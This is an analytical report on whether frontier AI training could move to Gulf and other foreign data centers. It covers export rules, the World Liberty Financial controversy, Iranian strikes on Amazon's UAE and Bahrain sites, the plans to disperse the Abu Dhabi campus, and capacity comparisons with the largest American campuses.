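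There is evidence for both views. Finished buildings are waiting for power in Texas, and voters favored limits on data centers in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures decided by November 20, according to IBTimes UK. But developers have 58 GW under construction across the country, and those sites will need chips. The Senate has passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. If it becomes law, the bill will help American sites use more of the chips, although new lines would still take years to build.

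So far, the Gulf has displaced little American capacity. The first two buildings in Abu Dhabi have about 0.3% as much capacity as the American projects under construction, and the full 5 GW would be less than 9%. Chip deliveries have also been small. Just Security reports that Humain announced plans for 600,000 chips over three years, but its November 2025 authorization covered 35,000. Only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42 before the July rule.

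The pressure to follow competitors abroad is also weak at present. Just Security cites a model by two of its authors in which connecting a 100 MW data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the war, compared with two years in the United States. After accounting for war-related delays and insurance, a UAE data center would probably earn less than an American one.

China can't realistically supply a record training campus today, which weakens export supporters' argument that a refusal would send Gulf buyers there. According to LCRS Politica, China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, and the approval of 879,868 American chips for Chinese buyers also suggests a shortage. Egan reports that Huawei got more than 2.9 million of its leading chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a shell company. But she expects China to export aggressively once it can, so the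 supporters' argument will get stronger with time. It is already stronger for smaller data centers that only run finished models.

Trump's proposed tax would stop companies from moving AI training abroad by making foreign sites too expensive. According to AP, he justified it by saying that "China will take all of them" but gave no tax rate, date or list of companies. Only Congress can create a new tax, and it isn't clear which existing powers he could use instead.

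This objection applies to close allies as much as to the Gulf. Trump singled out a proposed data center in Finland and said his administration wouldn't let it go ahead. A general tax would also apply to Microsoft in Narvik and Meta in Alberta. Mistral is French, so it would avoid the tax unless the tax also covered Nvidia's stake in the Fouju campus.

### Oversight of a run abroad

Egan argues for keeping training close to home partly because a frontier model can turn out to have dangerous abilities that its developer didn't expect. She wants the people who first discover them to be in a country Washington trusts. Just Security adds that the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf, which also makes it harder to protect the weights.

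Some safety laws apply even when a model is trained abroad. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It applies to the company that trains the model, and its definition of a frontier model doesn't depend on where the chips are. OpenAI would therefore have much the same duties for a training run in Abu Dhabi as for one in Texas. The European Union's AI Act likewise covers models sold in Europe, wherever they were trained.

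Checking compliance is harder abroad. A US court can order an American company to produce its records, but an American inspector can't enter a data center in Abu Dhabi without the UAE's consent. Export licenses gave BIS one way to address this, because it could make access and reporting a condition of shipping the chips. Companies that no longer need a license don't have to accept such conditions. Private auditors work under contract, so a developer could use them in any country that admits them.

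Egan suggests building frontier sites with Australia and the United Kingdom. Her model is Pine Gap, a secret facility in the Australian desert, established by a 1966 treaty and staffed jointly by Americans and Australians. Canada and Norway could offer similar arrangements, since both already do sensitive defense work with the United States, but neither is on her list of priority partners. France would be less likely to give Americans a say in running a site because its government highly values technological independence.

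### World Liberty Financial

Critics also argue that money for the president's family influenced the decision to let the UAE have the chips. On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration, an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business the Trump family had recently started. The first $250 million included $187 million for Trump family entities and at least $31 million for entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

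In a second transaction, MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund that BIS has promised to treat favorably, invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. It paid in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. A stablecoin's issuer keeps the buyers' dollars in reserve and usually earns the interest. At 4%, the interest on $2 billion would be $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stay in circulation.

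Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July export rule a "corrupt deal" and asked for the commerce secretary to testify, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), which carries a CNBC report. In June, Senate Democrats alleged that the UAE received a series of favorable decisions after investing in the Trump family's business, according to IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026).

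The White House denies any conflict of interest. A World Liberty spokesman called claims linking the deal to chip policy "100% false" and said neither Trump nor Witkoff had been involved in the deal, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that he hadn't discussed chips for the UAE with Trump family members or World Liberty executives. Trump said in November that he knew "nothing about" the company and that his sons ran it.

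The public evidence shows that favorable decisions followed the payments, but not that the payments caused them. The Senate Democrats' report didn't establish an exchange of favors, and the administration had other reasons to reward the UAE, which fought alongside the United States against Iran. The payments are still a risk for a developer with a campus in Abu Dhabi, because they give a later government a reason to reopen those decisions.

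That scrutiny will increase in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. Warren should then become chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls as well as banks. On December 4, four House Democrats asked regulators to investigate World Liberty and to pause or deny its bank charter application, citing the 38% stake that Trump and his sons own (The Block, *Democrats push to block World Liberty Financial bank charter after crypto turmoil*, 2026). In October, a shareholder of a competing stablecoin company sued, alleging that the Emirati deals violated the Constitution's ban on unapproved payments from foreign states to federal officials. No court has ruled on the claim.

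The charge applies only to the UAE. MGX also co-owns the Fouju campus in France, but France, Norway and Canada could all import the chips freely before any of these payments.

### The hosts' own objections

Host governments worry about depending on the United States. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi would more likely try to keep G42's current export status than restructure the company to meet the April deadline. EnterpriseAM points out that if G42 became American, it would damage the idea that a Gulf company can be a major force in AI without belonging to either superpower.

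Events in November showed how much can depend on one person. Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive after the president intervened, three days after Trump threatened the tax, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, told the newspaper that American unpredictability was both a risk and a "tremendous opportunity" for the UAE, because companies are looking for more stable places to put their data.

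Others see dependence as a step toward independence. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf gains autonomy over time by becoming part of America's computing network. Eric Leandri, whose Abu Dhabi company Aleria sells AI systems that governments run themselves, remains committed to Nvidia and argues that sovereignty doesn't require making everything at home.

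Wealthy democracies have similar concerns. The Dutch parliament has voted for a national cloud under Dutch control, Egan reports, and the European Commission has called "excessive dependence" on foreign infrastructure an economic security risk. These countries worry less about losing access to chips than about American companies and courts accessing their data under the CLOUD Act, the 2018 law that covers data American companies store abroad.

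Some governments have proposed data embassies, which are data centers where the host country agrees to respect another country's law. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia has one in Luxembourg that holds backups of Estonian government records. Luxembourg's officials can't enter it without Estonia's permission. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft law that would extend the idea to commercial data centers. The draft would let a foreign government run a site in the kingdom under its own law, and would let customers of some commercial sites keep their data under the law of an approved foreign country. The UAE and France agreed in February 2025 to look into "virtual data embassies" as part of their cooperation on AI.

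A data embassy protects its owner from the host's courts and police, but an American company operating it would still have to obey American courts. It would also still need an export license for its chips and power from the host's grid. For a frontier training run, a data embassy might be more useful to the US government. A treaty could put a data hall in Abu Dhabi under American law and give American inspectors the right to enter it, which would answer much of the objection about oversight for as long as the UAE kept to the treaty.

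## War damage and the plan to disperse the Abu Dhabi campus

Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE in the first days of March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Amazon hadn't fully restored its service there by late October. The UAE is considering spreading the 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus over several sites, which would make it harder to disable but leave fewer chips at each site.

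### What the drones broke

Amazon divides its UAE cloud region into three availability zones, each with one or more data centers, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. On March 1, flying objects struck a data center in one zone and started a fire, according to Amazon status notices copied by the monitoring service IsDown in *Increased Error Rates* (2026). The fire department cut the power, including the backup generators. By the next morning, a second zone had also lost power. Amazon then confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities. The strikes and the water used to fight the fire caused damage, including to the buildings and their power supply. The cooling systems also needed repairs.

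Amazon's main storage service can survive the loss of one zone. It kept working normally after the first strike but began to fail when the second zone went down. Spreading data over several zones protects well against ordinary fires and equipment faults, which rarely hit two zones at once, but an enemy can attack several zones on the same day.

Amazon's estimates of the repair time in the UAE kept growing:

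| Amazon's notice | Expected recovery |
|---|---|
| March 1 | several hours |
| March 2 | at least a day, then "prolonged" |
| April 30 | several months |
| September 15 | data held only in one zone lost, no date for the rest |

Amazon said in April that its damaged UAE cloud region would take several months to recover, and 37 services were still disrupted that week (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). By September, Amazon listed all three of the region's zones as affected, although one had run normally in March.

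Bahrain fared worse than that, where a drone that landed near an Amazon facility in March cut power to one zone, and the loss of a second zone in April took Amazon's whole cloud region there offline. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed an attack on an Amazon building in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility*. Most customers had already moved by September. That month, Amazon gave up on recovering any data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

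The drone strikes may have destroyed few of the computers. *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026), from the minor outlet Tech Newsday, cites internal reporting that one site lost 14 server racks outright, with others affected. Fourteen racks would be about 2% of those in one of the Abu Dhabi campus's 100 MW buildings. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, says in UA.News' *Iran warns of possible attacks on regional data centers and cables* that an attacker doesn't need to destroy the servers, because a data center stops without power, cooling or network connections.

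A developer that kept copies of its unfinished model in another country would still lose the use of its chips. The servers and networks of a 1 GW campus cost about $430 million a month, so a six-month outage would waste about $2.6 billion.

### Threats since the strikes

In late March the Revolutionary Guards named 17 American companies and G42 as potential targets. On April 3 they released a video that zoomed in on Stargate UAE and threatened to destroy energy and technology sites linked to the United States and Israel. Iran would retaliate if the United States attacked its power plants, according to *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* (Thubron, 2026).

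The video also revealed where the complex is. Two sources confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked during the war. Even if Iran never aims at the data center, a missile meant for the base could hit it by mistake, or debris from an interception could fall on it. Thubron reports that falling debris has already slightly damaged the front of a building that Oracle uses in Dubai.

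The fighting eased after the spring, but a 14-point agreement signed on June 17 didn't end it. In October Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, warned that data centers, AI sites and communications cables in the region could be attacked in a new war with the United States. The cables matter less for training than for serving users, since a training run needs little outside traffic until the developer copies out the weights. That month Iran's parliament speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, threatened to punish governments and funds that give money, land or energy to AI companies he considers complicit in attacks on Iran.

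Rezaei also told CNN that attacks on data centers could cause an economic crisis worse than that of 1929. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* points out that he offered no evidence and that most American AI infrastructure is elsewhere. But stopping a training run in Abu Dhabi would take much less damage than causing a depression. When Rezaei gave the interview, talks had stalled and Iran was under a US naval blockade, so renewed fighting was a realistic possibility.

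Saudi Arabia is also under attack from Yemen's Houthi movement, an ally of Iran. The Houthis claimed responsibility for an October 10 strike on Riyadh's international airport that killed 13 people and wounded more than 300, according to *One dead in new attack on Saudi airport* (2026). A second attack the next day killed one more person. The Houthis also hit the airport at Dammam, the other city where Humain had planned to open its first data centers. In nine days they attacked five Saudi airports and killed 20 people, according to Shafaq News' *Houthis claim missile strike on Riyadh airport and Saudi forces* (2026).

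Saudi air defenses shot down many other drones and missiles that week, but the attacks show that those defenses can't reliably protect a large, fixed building even in the capital. Oxagon, in the far northwest, is probably also within range, since Houthi drones have hit the Israeli port of Eilat, which is farther from Yemen.

### What Reuters' sources described

Reuters reported on September 11 that Emirati officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after the first strikes. Its six unnamed sources included a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of the six said the campus would now probably become a network of data centers across the UAE.

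Officials are considering putting some of the halls underground and placing those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Interceptors and electronic jammers would protect the sites. The plans probably also include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt, is expected to go ahead at the original site with some added protection. G42 said that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were under continuous review "in line with the security, resilience and operational standards expected of critical infrastructure". This is compatible with the sources' account, because G42 could build the first phase on schedule while redesigning the rest.

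Reuters couldn't determine how close the government was to approving a new master plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. The number and location of the new sites aren't public. The Next Web repeated the story the same day but hadn't confirmed it independently (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). The plan was still not final in late October, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

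The idea fits a wider change in Emirati planning. Dubai may also put parts of its new airport underground, according to *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026).

### The price of spreading out

Suppose the government divides the remaining 4 GW into ten sites with 400 MW of IT load each. At a PUE of 1.25, each site draws 500 MW and needs its own transmission lines and substation. If the substations use 250 MW transformers, each site needs two plus a spare in case one fails, or 30 across all ten sites. A single campus could manage with 22, including two spares. The eight extra transformers would be affordable but would take a long time to get.

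Every site also needs land, guards, network cables and an operations team. Most backup generators and cooling units serve a particular hall, so splitting the campus into more sites wouldn't require many more of them unless officials want full duplicates. If dispersal and duplicate equipment together added 20% to the cost of land, buildings and utility works, 4 GW would cost $9.6 billion more. That is about 6% of the full cost including chips, and Abu Dhabi could afford it.

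Dispersal would also complicate the power supply, which is the UAE's main attraction, because sites in Dubai or the northern emirates would involve other utilities. Dubai does have some spare capacity.

For a record training run, the bigger loss is having fewer chips at one site. A 400 MW site can power about 128,000 chips in VR200 racks, less than a fifth of what Fairwater could run in 2028. A developer could link several sites for one run, but would need much more network capacity between them.

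Splitting the campus across ten sites would make the UAE less vulnerable to a single lucky hit. The planned campus would have around fifty buildings, and one drone would normally disable only one of them. But a hit on a substation, gas plant or bundle of cables that they share could disable many at once. Ten sites wouldn't all depend on the same substation.

But dispersal within one small country doesn't protect against a campaign of strikes. Amazon's zones were already separate sites, and Iran still disabled two of them within a day. The northern mountains are also closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is. Ten sites are harder to defend than one, because sites in different emirates would each need their own air-defense battery. A single battery like those in Israel's Iron Dome system can protect about 150 square kilometers, nearly six times the area of the planned campus.

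### Nets, interceptors and concrete

The cheapest protection is a net that catches drones before they reach the building, or a jammer that disrupts their navigation, security analysts told EnterpriseAM. Neither stops a ballistic missile. Interceptors can, though never with certainty. If the defenses stop each incoming drone with a probability of 95%, the chance of stopping all 50 drones in a large attack is:

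0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

With 99%, it is 61%. A data center therefore also has to keep working after a hit, and thick concrete and duplicate power and cooling help it do so.

Moving underground protects the chips well, but all the heat still has to leave through fans, chillers or cooling towers at the surface, and the power still arrives through a substation, usually outdoors. An attacker could target that equipment instead. The owner can spread it out and keep spares, which should shorten an outage from months to weeks, but a 400 MW hall will always have a lot of equipment in the open air.

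Warning time also helps limit the losses from an attack. A ballistic missile crosses the roughly 240 km from the Iranian coast to Abu Dhabi in only minutes, but a slow attack drone needs more than an hour, which is long enough for a developer to save the state of its model and for the staff to reach shelter.

It is unclear who would pay for all this. In June 2025, before the present war, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, criticized the idea of building America's largest data centers within easy range of Iran. He proposed that American companies building in the Gulf contribute $3 billion a year to their defense, according to Parkiet's *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej* (2025). That would add about 12% to the yearly cost of servers and networks if spread over 5 GW of data centers, but 58% if spread over only the 1 GW of Stargate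 UAE, so air defense would cost much less per chip if the Gulf builds a lot.

### Shipping, gas and insurance

Abu Dhabi's ports are inside the Gulf, so ships from Asia or Europe must pass through the Strait of Hormuz, on Iran's coast. EnterpriseAM reports that the strait's closure has delayed some Gulf data-center projects, though others are late because of the worldwide equipment shortage.

Chips can be flown in, avoiding the Strait of Hormuz. A rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so the racks for 100,000 GB300s weigh around 1,900 tonnes, and large cargo aircraft could deliver them in about 20 flights. Heavy transformers and turbines are harder to deliver. Ships can unload them at Fujairah, on the UAE's other coast, but moving them on by road is slow and awkward. Oxagon's port is on the Red Sea, so ships can reach it without passing through Hormuz, but those from Asia have to pass Yemen.

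Khazna's claim that equipment stored on site kept Stargate UAE on schedule is plausible, since the first two buildings did make progress, but it is the builder's own account. Stockpiling also helps only with equipment bought before a disruption starts, and Khazna may have to buy and ship much of the equipment for the next 800 MW during wartime.

Gas supply is less of a worry for the first phase. Two buildings that together draw 250 MW need about 34 million cubic feet of gas a day if an efficient plant powers them, which is under 2% of what the Dolphin pipeline normally brings from Qatar. The full campus would be more exposed. If an attack on Qatar's gas plants stopped the pipeline, the UAE would lose enough gas to generate more than 10 GW, and on a hot night the government would have to choose between powering the campus and powering air conditioning. Abu Dhabi could replace part of the lost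 supply with gas it normally liquefies for export.

The war has also made insurance much more expensive, according to EnterpriseAM, which gives no figures. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so an owner who wants war cover has to buy it separately. If that cost 1% of the insured value a year, the annual premium for a gigawatt of data centers would be $380 million. This would add as much to the owner's costs as a rise of almost 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in the price of electricity, enough to cancel the Gulf's advantage in cheap gas power. A state-backed owner such as G42 could leave the site uninsured, but an American cloud company would find that harder to explain to its shareholders.

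Banks are still lending for power plants in Abu Dhabi, including loans for the Taweelah C gas plant that came nine months into the war. EWEC's contract to buy the plant's power protects those lenders, but lenders to a data center depend on a tenant who might leave. Tahir Gok, a consultant who follows the region's data centers, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about further investment.

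### How manageable is the risk?

Work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has continued without broad stoppages. In September Microsoft said it would invest over $10 billion in the region by 2030, though only $2 billion of that was new. Khazna's commercial chief told Khaleej Times that all its existing data centers stayed in operation, but that is little evidence of how they would cope with a hit. The facilities known to have lost service to the strikes belonged to an American company, and Stargate UAE has four American partners.

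A rough calculation also supports the optimists. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that an attack shuts a campus for six months, the campus loses an average of 5% of its computing time. A developer whose chips would otherwise wait a year for an American grid connection would accept that loss, provided it didn't have to pay to replace the chips. But the one-in-ten figure is only an assumption, and the risk rises with the value of the target. A campus hosting the world's largest training run would tempt an attacker much more than 200 MW of ordinary computing.

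Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is more pessimistic. He told EnterpriseAM that data centers are "soft targets" and that protecting them makes the economics of building in the Gulf less certain. He already opposed large American AI data centers there before the war because he thinks they make the United States too dependent on other countries. He also believes many companies are waiting to see what happens.

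OpenAI may be one of them. It was expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus, but well over a year after the announcement no one had signed a lease for that share, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Khazna said in August that customers had leased all the capacity it was building. Both accounts can be true if G42 or another company holds the lease on the first two buildings. Unless OpenAI has signed since September, it can still see how the war develops before committing to a gigawatt.

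## Whether one training run could be larger abroad

If every developer keeps to its announced schedule, the Abu Dhabi campus could power a training run of at most about 710 MW at the end of 2028. That is less than a third of the IT load Microsoft plans for Fairwater by then, and the largest known Saudi and Norwegian AI sites would be smaller than Abu Dhabi's. Abu Dhabi could catch up in 2030 if American developers added nothing to their largest campuses after 2028. By then a developer may not need one giant campus, because Google and OpenAI have already spread single training runs over several buildings or clusters.

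### From power, buildings and chips to a run

The number of chips that can run at a site depends on firm power, finished buildings and permitted chips. The size of the largest run also depends on how the site is shared:

run = smallest of (firm power, finished buildings, permitted chips) × tenant's share × run's share

All capacities are in megawatts of IT load, so firm power is the site power the host can guarantee, divided by the peak PUE. The formula takes the smallest of power, building capacity and chip supply because a site needs all three to run. For example, a site with power for 700 MW, buildings for 300 MW and ample chips can run 300 MW. If one developer rents two thirds of that and uses half its chips for its largest training run, the run gets 100 MW.

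Neither share can exceed 100%, so the run cannot be larger than the smallest of the three figures. The next table shows all three for the end of each year if announced schedules hold.

| MW of IT load | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi: firm power | 710 | 710 | 3,000 |
| Abu Dhabi: finished buildings | 300 | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| Abu Dhabi: permitted chips | no set limit | no set limit | no set limit |
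| Oxagon: firm power | assumed ample | assumed ample | assumed ample |
| Oxagon: finished buildings | 50 | 100 | 360 |
| Oxagon: permitted chips | 140 | 200 | 340 |
| Narvik: firm power | 230 | 230 | 230 |
| Narvik: finished buildings | 100 | 230 | 520 |
| Narvik: permitted chips | no set limit | no set limit | no set limit |

Abu Dhabi's power figures come from the rough estimate for an August evening, which left 1.0 GW for the campus in 2026 and 4.2 GW in 2030. The same method gives about 1 GW in 2028, because growth in ordinary demand uses up the capacity added by the two plants due in 2027. The table assumes that EWEC also reserves 1 GW for the campus in 2027. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the campus can run 710 MW of IT equipment on 1 GW.

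The 300 MW of buildings in 2027 consists of the first two buildings and the one more that Khazna's construction figures allow. The 1,000 MW in 2028 is G42's own target. Nobody has given a date for the rest of the campus, so the 2030 figure assumes that construction keeps accelerating, at a rate explained below. OpenAI can import chips without a license or a numerical limit. If Washington instead limited the campus to G42's reported 100,000 chips a year, the total by the end of 2030 would be about 1,450 MW.

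Oxagon is the largest Saudi campus under construction at a known site. Its developers expect 100 MW in 2028 and say part of that may open in late 2027. The table assumes that part is half. The 360 MW first phase has no completion date, so the table's date of 2030 is a guess. Humain's export authorization covers about 68 MW of chips, and the table assumes that Humain gets another authorization of the same size every year and sends all the chips to Oxagon.

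At Narvik, the contractor should finish 100 MW in 2027. The table assumes that the other 130 MW follows in 2028, and the original plan for 520 MW in 2030. But the grid operator has stopped reserving power for new data centers, so the site stays at 230 MW. (Norway's largest data-center project is bigger, at more than 375 MW, but it isn't publicly known to be for AI.)

### Three cases against the American plans

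The second case stretches these schedules by the slip ratios of earlier projects. With a ratio of 1.4, the Abu Dhabi campus would have 300 MW at the end of 2028, 43 months after work started. The original schedule reaches that capacity in month 31, at the end of 2027. The third case keeps the announced schedule but spreads any capacity beyond the first gigawatt across other sites, so no site exceeds 1,000 MW.

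| Ceiling on one run, MW of IT load | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, announced schedule | 300 | 710 | 2,300 |
| Abu Dhabi, slip ratio 1.4 | 200 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Abu Dhabi, slip ratio 2.0 | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| Abu Dhabi, dispersed | 300 | 710 | 1,000 |
| Oxagon, announced schedule | 50 | 100 | 340 |
| Oxagon, slip ratio 1.4 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Narvik, announced schedule | 100 | 230 | 230 |
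| Narvik, slip ratio 1.4 | 0 | 100 | 230 |
| Largest US campus, dated plans | 1,531 | 2,263 | at least 2,263 |
| Largest US campus, if construction stopped now | 1,246 | 1,246 | 1,246 |

The American plans are for Colossus 2 in February 2027 and Fairwater in May 2028, according to Epoch AI. The last row shows what Colossus 2 already had at the end of November 2026, when Epoch AI ranked it ahead of New Carlisle again.

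Only one foreign figure in the table exceeds what Memphis has today. On the announced schedule, Abu Dhabi would have 2,300 MW in 2030, about the same as Fairwater two and a half years earlier. The power estimate for Abu Dhabi could be off by a couple of gigawatts, but this hardly changes the comparison before 2030, because even with ample power the campus would have only 1,000 MW of buildings in 2028.

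Power matters more in the later years. If neither of the large gas plants due in 2029 is running by August 2030, the grid would be about 1 GW short on a hot evening even without the campus. The stretched cases assume both plants start by the end of that year.

American schedules slip as well. Epoch AI's November 2025 *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Fairwater would be fully operational by September 2027, eight months before the current completion date. Another delay of that length would push it to January 2029. New Carlisle would then be the largest campus at the end of 2028, with 1,925 MW if it finished on time.

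It is much less certain what the United States will have in 2030, because the dated plans stop in 2028. Extrapolating from older data, Epoch AI estimated that the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 GW. That now looks high. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and at that rate it would reach about 4.7 GW by May 2028, twice what is planned for Fairwater. Still, Abu Dhabi could lead only if American growth almost stopped. The pauses in Texas and elsewhere could contribute to such a slowdown, but OpenAI's lease for 8 GW in Ohio shows that developers aren't planning for one.

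The shares make Abu Dhabi's position worse in 2030. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the 5 GW campus, or 1 GW, which would be 43% of 2,300 MW. In 2028 it might have the whole site. Suppose it then gives half its chips there to one run, and Anthropic does the same at New Carlisle, where it is the only user:

Abu Dhabi, end of 2028: 710 MW × 100% × 50% = 355 MW

New Carlisle, end of 2028: 1,925 MW × 100% × 50% ≈ 960 MW

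OpenAI's run in Abu Dhabi would be larger only if Anthropic used less than a fifth of New Carlisle for its largest run. The 50% figure is only an assumption.

The network could lower Abu Dhabi's figure further, because a 355 MW run would have to span two of Khazna's planned 250 MW clusters.

Power-rich hosts aren't clearly ahead of other foreign sites either. According to Epoch AI, a data center in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, had 240 MW by January 2026, more than Abu Dhabi's first two buildings. In Norway, OpenAI has used a 42 MW site run by the cloud company CoreWeave since July 2025.

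### How fast the rest could go up

If the first two buildings open in December 2026, Abu Dhabi will have gone from announcement to 200 MW in about 19 months, or 10.5 MW a month. At that pace, reaching 5 GW would take almost 40 years. If the developers instead double the amount they build in each 19-month period, they will add 400 MW, then 800 MW, then 1,600 MW.

| Pace | 1 GW | 5 GW |
|---|---|---|
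| Constant, 200 MW every 19 months | April 2033 | December 2064 |
| Doubling every 19 months | spring 2029 | September 2032 |
| The pace of Colossus 2 from December 2026 | January 2028 | autumn 2033 |

Assuming a constant pace is too pessimistic, because crews can work on eight buildings at once and don't have to design the halls or clear the first plots again. The first phase shows that one batch of buildings takes about a year and a half. The size of the next batch depends on tenants, chips and power.

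To reach the full gigawatt by its target of October 2028, G42 must add 800 MW in 22 months, or 36 MW a month. That is about three and a half times the pace so far, but feasible if the buildings are built at the same time. Reaching 5 GW by the end of 2030 would require adding nearly 100 MW a month, and the grid could supply only about 60% of the finished campus's power.

Colossus 2 is the fastest American build on this scale. Work started in February 2025, and Epoch AI puts its power at 239 MW by October 2025, 946 MW by June 2026 and 1,246 MW by the end of November 2026. That is an average of 59 MW a month, more than five times as fast as Abu Dhabi. Quartz (2026) reported a projection that the site would reach gigawatt scale in 12 months. It took closer to 15 by Epoch AI's measure, which counts the power of the whole site.

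xAI's earlier campus, Colossus 1, went up in 122 days, according to OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2*. That record covers a smaller cluster in a former factory, so it is a poor guide to how fast anyone could build a gigawatt in the desert. But xAI's results show that the United States isn't slow everywhere. A developer willing to bring its own turbines has built faster than a Gulf state with a single buyer and a cleared site.

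Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of the proposed data centers above 100 MW, that half of those built will reach their planned capacity, and that customers will actively use about 25% of the planned power. For the 5 GW campus, that would be 1.25 GW, not much more than Stargate UAE alone. The 25% figure is an average across the industry's proposals, and a state-backed campus may do better.

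### What the tenants say the sites are for

No partner in the Gulf campuses has publicly announced a plan to train a particular frontier model there. The Stargate UAE partners promised "nation-scale compute, and low latency inferencing" in their joint release, according to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*. Low latency helps users of a finished model but does not affect a training run.

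OpenAI comes closest to describing a training site. It called Stargate its vision for "frontier-scale compute capacity around the world", but the rest of its announcement is about nationwide access to ChatGPT and computing for people within 2,000 miles. Khaleej Times reported that the UAE's ambassador, Al Otaiba, likewise said the campus could "serve roughly half the world's population".

Later statements have also been about inference rather than training. In October 2026 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, linked the campus to exporting AI services, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. On November 2 OpenAI and G42 announced a partnership with Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, which will use OpenAI's models to plan production, shipping and sales. UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026) reports that ADNOC expects to prepare field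 plans in hours instead of months.

The UAE develops its own models. Cabral names Jais, from G42's cloud company Core42, and K2 Think, from an Abu Dhabi university. ADNOC also has a language model with 70 billion parameters. 100,000 GB300s could train a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens in roughly a day, so local projects like these don't need a gigawatt.

The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that OpenAI won't train in Abu Dhabi, because developers rarely say in advance where they will train a model. But the statements do affect the tenant's share. It will be hard to give all the campus's chips to one run for three months when computing has been promised to governments, oil companies and half the world's population.

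Some training work also resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Producing the attempts takes a lot of computing but little communication. A campus in Abu Dhabi could generate them for a model whose weights are updated in Wisconsin. The campus would need a fresh copy of the model from time to time, which could be sent over a fast line in minutes. The security problem remains, since the current weights would be in Abu Dhabi.

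### One run at several sites

Developers can also divide the main training computation between sites. The simplest method is data parallelism. A large run already keeps many copies of the model, so developers can put some of the copies at each site and have the sites pool their results after every batch. The amount of data each site sends depends on the size of the model.

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for decentralized training, so a developer needs its own fiber. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*, training a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

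Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyzes a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km fiber ring connects the sites. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and the chips would need about five seconds to process each batch. To keep delays to five days or less over a 100-day run, the sites would have to finish each exchange of data within 250 milliseconds.

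Light in fiber covers a kilometer in about 5 microseconds, so distance adds only 24 milliseconds. Sending the data takes longer. At 16 bits per parameter:

72 trillion × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits

1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

The total is about 0.22 seconds, just within the limit. Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, but that capacity is affordable on land. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers.

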